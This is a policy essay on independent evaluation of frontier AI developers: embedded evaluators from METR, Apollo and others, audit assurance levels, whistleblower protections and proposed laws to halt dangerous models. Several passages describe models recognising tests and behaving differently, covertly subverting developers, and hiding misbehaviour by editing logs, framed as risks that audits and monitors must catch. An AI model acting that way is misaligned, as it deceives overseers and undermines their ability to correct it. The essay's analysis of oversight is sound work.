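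METR's reviews show how much the early steps toward outside verification vary. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, so it could compare what Anthropic knew with what it planned to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. In November, METR drew on about 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic alone.

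METR now opens its reports with a statement about redactions that is worth reading before the findings. For the four-company pilot, METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so, and readers can check much of the reasoning. Its November assessment of Anthropic's pace was heavily redacted, so readers have to take a good deal of it on trust.

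### AVERI's levels of assurance

The most developed design for such checks comes from Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which opened in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank trying to work out how to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, and that some of its donors work at leading AI companies.

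*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because a developer that promises very little can easily keep its promises. If a developer said only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, auditors could confirm that it had done so without learning whether it should have paused.

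In a conversation for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for auditing companies instead of individual models. By the time auditors finish with one model, the company may be using its successor. Company audits would cover the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

AVERI's paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. It recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to The Decoder, Level 1 roughly matched existing practice in January, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. This baseline would therefore mainly affect companies that rarely give outsiders access.

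Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, which rival governments could rely on even if they suspected each other of cheating. The US-China agreement at the center of Plan A would need something like it, since neither country would pause for years on the other's word.

At the higher levels, auditors also have to deal with what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. An AI company could show auditors a safer model than the one its staff use, or turn on extra monitoring for the week of the visit. Unlike Volkswagen's inspectors, AI auditors also face the possibility that a model will detect the test and change its behavior without anyone at the company intending it.

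### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In his September essay, Amodei said such evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

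Agreeing on terms took longer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

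Six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained.

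According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The team can't discuss what it sees even with METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects.

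Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator known to be in the top tier, whose terms attracted attention in October.

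OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitment under the White House Accord to allow independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

| Assessor | Main task | What it can publish |
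|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions it can publicly dispute |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
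| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. Six of its researchers will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims cover the model, its training and part of the safeguards. They are also specific enough that testing could show them to be false, so they suit an audit better than a general statement that a model is safe.

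Nobody in this first phase is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the four tasks covers OpenAI's spending on safety or the pace of its research. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.

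The assessors' contact with employees is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Evaluators who can speak freely only with approved employees will hear less of that.

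Apollo is also restricted in how it can use information from conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but in this case readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

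OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were less patient. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

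Anthropic's arrangement with METR clearly has a broader scope than OpenAI's and gives the assessor a stronger right to publish. But OpenAI uses several assessors, who can check one another's methods and are harder to dismiss all at once. METR works at both companies, so it can learn whether a weakness exists at only one of them, although its confidentiality rules limit how it can use the comparison.

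### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel isn't perfect. The reasoning behind bank examiners applies well to AI developers. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, and the public suffers if those risks materialize, so someone who answers to the public should work inside the bank.

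The most important difference between bank examiners and METR is who appoints them. A regulator assigns examiners to a bank, and the bank can't replace them with people it prefers. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would usually have to step aside.

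Money is a smaller problem because METR is funded by donations. Its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. METR depends on the companies mainly for access, since it would have little to evaluate if the leading developers shut it out.

Bank examiners also work in larger teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. Random sampling would help the team find common problems. If 2% of Anthropic's incident reports were seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one of 10,000 reports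 hid a major failure, a sample of that size would have a 1% chance of including it, and evidence of catastrophic risks may well be that rare.

METR can tell the public what it finds, including investors and Anthropic's own employees, whereas American bank examiners generally have to keep their findings about a particular bank confidential. But examiners rely on the regulator to force changes, and METR can't force any, so its influence depends heavily on how freely it can publish.

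### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

The best example of an outside judgement so far predates the new terms at Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this argument from eight claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and another model that it calls Model 2. The most important are that:

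- the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely
- the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low
- if a model did have unnoticed misalignment of the pervasive kind, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe

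Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made some minor changes after the company's feedback without altering any conclusion.

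The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

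The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of hidden pervasive misalignment, that safeguards would fail against it 40% of the time, and that the model has a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The risk is 5% × 40% × 5%, or 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%, yet Anthropic could repeat every test and get the same results.

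The doubt about Anthropic's methods is at least as serious. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the risk is high, and that the company's methods correctly indicate a low risk 95% of the time when it is low. If they also detect 90% of high-risk cases, a reassuring report lowers the chance of high risk from 10% to about 1%. If they detect only 20% of those cases, the report lowers the chance to about 8.6%, so readers learn little from it.

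METR's work on Anthropic's pace makes this more pressing. In May, METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company's February argument about the risks of automated research missed the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. It also cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. In November, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, and capability is growing about twice as fast as it used to, that reason will stop applying sooner than Anthropic's figures implied.

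METR deserves credit for publishing such criticism while Anthropic held a veto, and Anthropic deserves credit for not using it. But the overall verdict was that the risk was low, which is an easy conclusion for a company to publish. Nobody has yet seen what happens under these terms when an evaluator concludes that a company's newest model is too dangerous to use.

### Evidence that the public can't see

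In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks in AI research, among other material. Those bottlenecks will largely determine whether progress speeds up or levels off. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team disagreed about some questions. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that its report was not fully transparent about the evidence and that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

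Anthropic's worry about giving competitors a roadmap is reasonable, and secrets are at greater risk when more people know them. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organization with inside knowledge of several frontier developers is an obvious target.

Companies could keep redacted evidence from the public and still reduce the need for trust by letting a second evaluator examine it. If METR and an unconnected group read the same unpublished data and reached the same conclusion, outsiders could be more confident in it without seeing the data. The second group would need its own access to the originals, because a summary from METR would repeat any of METR's mistakes.

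Developers can publish some evidence from the start. Anthropic now publishes a measure of how much of its research and development Claude leads, which had reached 26% in August. In November, McCandlish promised a fuller company analysis of the pace of progress and Anthropic's position under its own policy, as ETV Bharat reported. Outsiders can use such figures to follow a trend from month to month without learning much about how to build a model.

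The weakness of the 26% figure is that Anthropic decides which tasks count as led by Claude. An embedded evaluator could check this by reclassifying a random sample of tasks. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to notice if the true share were 35%. The figure would also be more informative alongside a measure of oversight, such as the share of Claude-led work that a person examined closely before anyone used it. If Claude led half of the research at two companies, their positions would be very different if people checked nearly all of that work at one and only a tenth at the other.

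### Tests that can't settle the question

Even an evaluator with complete access has to rely on an immature science. Anthropic warned in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behavior or abilities). According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company said existing tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Scores can change with the order of the answers or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and document their tests well enough for others to repeat them.

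Better documentation wouldn't stop models from recognizing tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage and warned that awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment tests. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report and says this awareness may be more common than it believes.

Records of real work are more reliable than tests, because a model has less reason to think it is being tested. This makes Apollo's claim about internal use especially valuable. It is also a reason to embed evaluators, since only someone inside the company can search such records. In October, METR described an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. That month METR also warned that AI systems might start hiding evidence of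 their misbehavior, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as their other critical systems. Without that protection, an evaluator who finds nothing in the logs can't rule out that a model edited them.

Despite these problems, an outside evaluator can establish some facts with confidence, such as whether a monitor was running, how much compute a safety team received, or whether a company broke a rule it had published. The most important question, whether a very capable model has aims of its own, is also the most uncertain, and an honest evaluator may have to say that nobody can tell.

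### When the answer is "not ready"

Under the terms announced this autumn, an evaluator who concludes that a company isn't ready can publish that conclusion, challenge the redactions and, as a last resort, leave and explain why. The evaluator can't stop a training run under these terms, so the company can fix the problem, dispute the finding or go ahead anyway.

So far, the most visible result of METR's reviews is that Anthropic revises its documents. In both March and May, METR reviewed one version of the company's argument and then a second that took account of planned changes. These revisions improve the public record, but a company can correct an argument without changing the conduct it is used to justify.

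Publication may also have affected what Anthropic told investors. Five days after METR released its two reports, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated research. The reports can't be the only reason, because Anthropic had hinted at this three days before they came out. Still, Anthropic would have found it awkward to tell investors it was below the threshold after Ajeya Cotra of METR had said publicly that the company appeared to have crossed it.

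Embarrassing a company by publishing an evaluator's findings works best when the company cares about its reputation and has time to respond. It would offer little protection if a rival were a month behind and the report were still waiting for redactions. A model can do a great deal of research in the weeks between a finding and its publication, so evaluators need a faster way to deliver urgent warnings. For example, an evaluator could have the right to take a finding to the company's board within a day, and to tell a government agency if the board did nothing.

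A developer could give its evaluator more influence without waiting for a law by agreeing in advance not to release a model, or even let employees use it, until the evaluator has accepted the safety case. To discourage the developer from switching to a more lenient evaluator, the agreement could run for several years and require the developer to publish its reasons for ending it early. The evaluator would also need protection from lobbying, lawsuits and perhaps bribes, since it could halt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

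Such an agreement would also have to specify what happens when the evaluator can't reach a conclusion. METR came close to this in its October review, where it thought the risk was probably low but that the company's evidence couldn't rule out misalignment with confidence. If the developer is allowed to proceed in such cases, it benefits from tests that are too weak to find anything. Refusing permission would give it a reason to pay for better tests, but it may have to wait a long time for a science that doesn't exist yet.

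## Who can enforce a commitment

An evaluator's warning or a company's own promise changes the company's plans only if somebody can act on it. How strongly a promise binds the company depends on who can invoke it, who can change it, and what the company loses by breaking it. If only the chief executive can invoke a promise, and the chief executive can also rewrite it, the promise is closer to a statement of intent than a commitment.

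A company that cared only about money would keep a promise if p × F were larger than G, where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. If releasing a model a month early would earn $400 million and the chance of punishment were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million to deter the company. Damage to a company's reputation adds to F, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

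### Who can halt a model

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, before changing the policy, but it did not need the Trust's approval. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without any outsider's consent.

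At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders decide. In July the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group. The executives who can overrule it are also responsible for OpenAI's revenue. But somebody has to make the final decision, and advisers can be wrong, so OpenAI could keep the override and make it harder to use, for example by requiring leaders to give the board written reasons before work continues.

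OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can hold back a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made that power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The power is therefore one of the few internal safeguards at a frontier developer that public officials can insist on, although they can't make the committee use it.

Authority is least clear at Google DeepMind, and the institute recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. OpenAI's leaders supported its pauses this year, so those pauses don't show how well such arrangements work in the harder case, when a safety body wants to stop and the chief executive doesn't.

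### Staff who report a broken promise

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize it. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

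The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to support open criticism. They wanted employees to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after those channels failed.

California's SB 53 has closed part of this gap. Large developers must now comply with their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that a developer broke its framework is reporting a violation of law. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report such violations, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the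 protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The law also doesn't specifically protect disclosures to journalists.

A Utah bill, HB 286, would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Companies can also discourage criticism through contracts. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

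### What existing law requires

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with safety frameworks, but none explicitly gives officials the power to stop a training run.

| Rule | Must a company follow its own framework? | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
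| RAISE Act | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code | Yes, if it has signed the safety chapter | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding |

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists other duties, including disclosing risk analyses, sharing internal assessments confidentially and reporting safety incidents within 15 days. The reporting deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

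SB 53's main weakness is that a company writes the framework it has to follow and can weaken it later if it publishes and justifies the change. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduces, says the compliance document contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If so, California can enforce the weaker document while Anthropic's better-known promises remain voluntary. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility in his defense.

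The fines are also small. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours. SB 53 therefore works mainly by exposing broken promises, which gives investors, employees and legislators information they can act on.

New York's law will impose similar duties with a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature removed that ban in the final agreement.

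The EU code comes closest to a duty to stop. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely across the EU, are acceptable. This promise covers training, but each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can restrict a model's sale or order a company to withdraw it from the EU market, but the company could still continue training in California. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

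Officials can also use laws written for other purposes. US export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on June 12, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. These measures restricted access to finished models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure their alignment. If a judge agreed, general state law would restrict testing and development in a way that none of the AI-specific rules does.

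The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. SB 53 therefore remains in force.

### Proposed powers to block a model

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. It would also let a federal official set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so a company couldn't meet its duty by promising very little. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes annual compliance audits and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation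 lasting a year could cost $365 million, or 7.3% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Trahan's office, would also require companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending to hire a licensed verification organization. The organization would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary.

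The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. These orders could stop training, but it would be difficult to show that a danger is "imminent" when it builds gradually. Under the bill, risk mitigation is also acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected AI to cure most diseases could use that test to justify a very large risk.

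Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, defines catastrophe the same way, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The important difference is that a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to suspend a model, and the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could request a suspension, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains.

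| Proposal, 2026 | Who could block a model | Condition | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce secretary, subject to later court review | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
| Amodei's fifth principle, November | Not settled | Capabilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards | Training or use |

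According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin objected that Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and would require the judge to consider the harm to the developer. The draft also seemed to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave people less protected than existing law does.

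Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and its scope for new regulations. The draft would require evaluators to register with the government but not to be licensed, and he feared this would let companies shop for the least demanding evaluator. He preferred the draft's provisions on evaluators' access to information and its requirement that they work continuously.

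Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had promoted for months and left out others that were too new. He said courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to such a substantial power, but not one so high that officials never used the power. He promised to revise the language on state laws and said the threshold came from California law and probably needed another look. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward.

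Amodei's five principles, published on November 30, go further than the draft. They are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had asked only for a power to block deployment. The pacing principle extends to training and doesn't require an imminent catastrophe. It is the closest of these proposals to a rule that T must wait for L, though Amodei has not yet said where the thresholds would be.

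Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that audits will have any force unless the law specifies who judges them and what happens after a bad result. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a different kind of bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

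Congress has passed none of these bills. Democrats will take control in January with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. A bill strong enough to stop training will probably need either Trump's consent or that many Republican votes.

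### Lobbying against stated positions

Critics say companies work against rules of the kind they endorse in public. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The following year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. OpenAI said such rules should be federal. That position is consistent, but it allows a company to oppose every state bill while Congress does nothing. The Future of Life Institute found a gap at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI between leaders' public messages and their companies' conduct or positions on legislation.

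The charge against Anthropic is mostly about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 the company irritated White House officials by lobbying against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But its October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting in exchange for a federal law that critics considered weak.

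Calvin also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later retreated from that claim. In a reply that Mowshowitz prints in full, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, but he defended its overall record. He noted that, when supporting regulation was politically risky, the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

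That support is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't oppose regulation in general. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, while the October draft concerned the government's power to stop a model, which could harm Anthropic far more. By November 30, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A revised draft bill would show whether Anthropic now asks legislators for the same things.

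### Agreements between rivals

If no law makes every AI company slow down, the companies could try to agree to slow down themselves, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay better products resembles an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety, holding that a group can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

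A company can legally pause alone, and companies can generally lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The legal risk comes from private agreements, such as a promise by two companies to delay their next training runs until both have better monitors. OpenAI's proposal for common capability limits would therefore need care.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader could have reached the same view independently. But successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful case can make company lawyers cautious.

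Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to coordinate on prices or shut out competitors. Guidance would show which talks the government considers legal, but it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'. A law that imposed the same slowdown on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other.

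Companies can still make joint commitments without such a law, as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia did in September when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord relies on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A signer that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

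The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is similarly loose. Signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Shared alerts could still help one company avoid another's mistake, and they are much easier to agree on than a pause.

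### The case against binding rules

Industry groups argue that different rules in each state would be expensive, especially for smaller firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies. In November, Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force.

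A more serious worry is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules in their own interest. Anthropic drafted a bill that would apply to its own work, and both that draft and the FRONTIER Act would have companies hire their own evaluators. Large developers could also favor complicated rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. Licensing evaluators, publishing their reports and limiting the rules to the largest companies would help. The FRONTIER Act would also require annual reports to Congress on whether evaluators remain independent of the industry. Voluntary commitments don't avoid capture, since companies write them entirely themselves.

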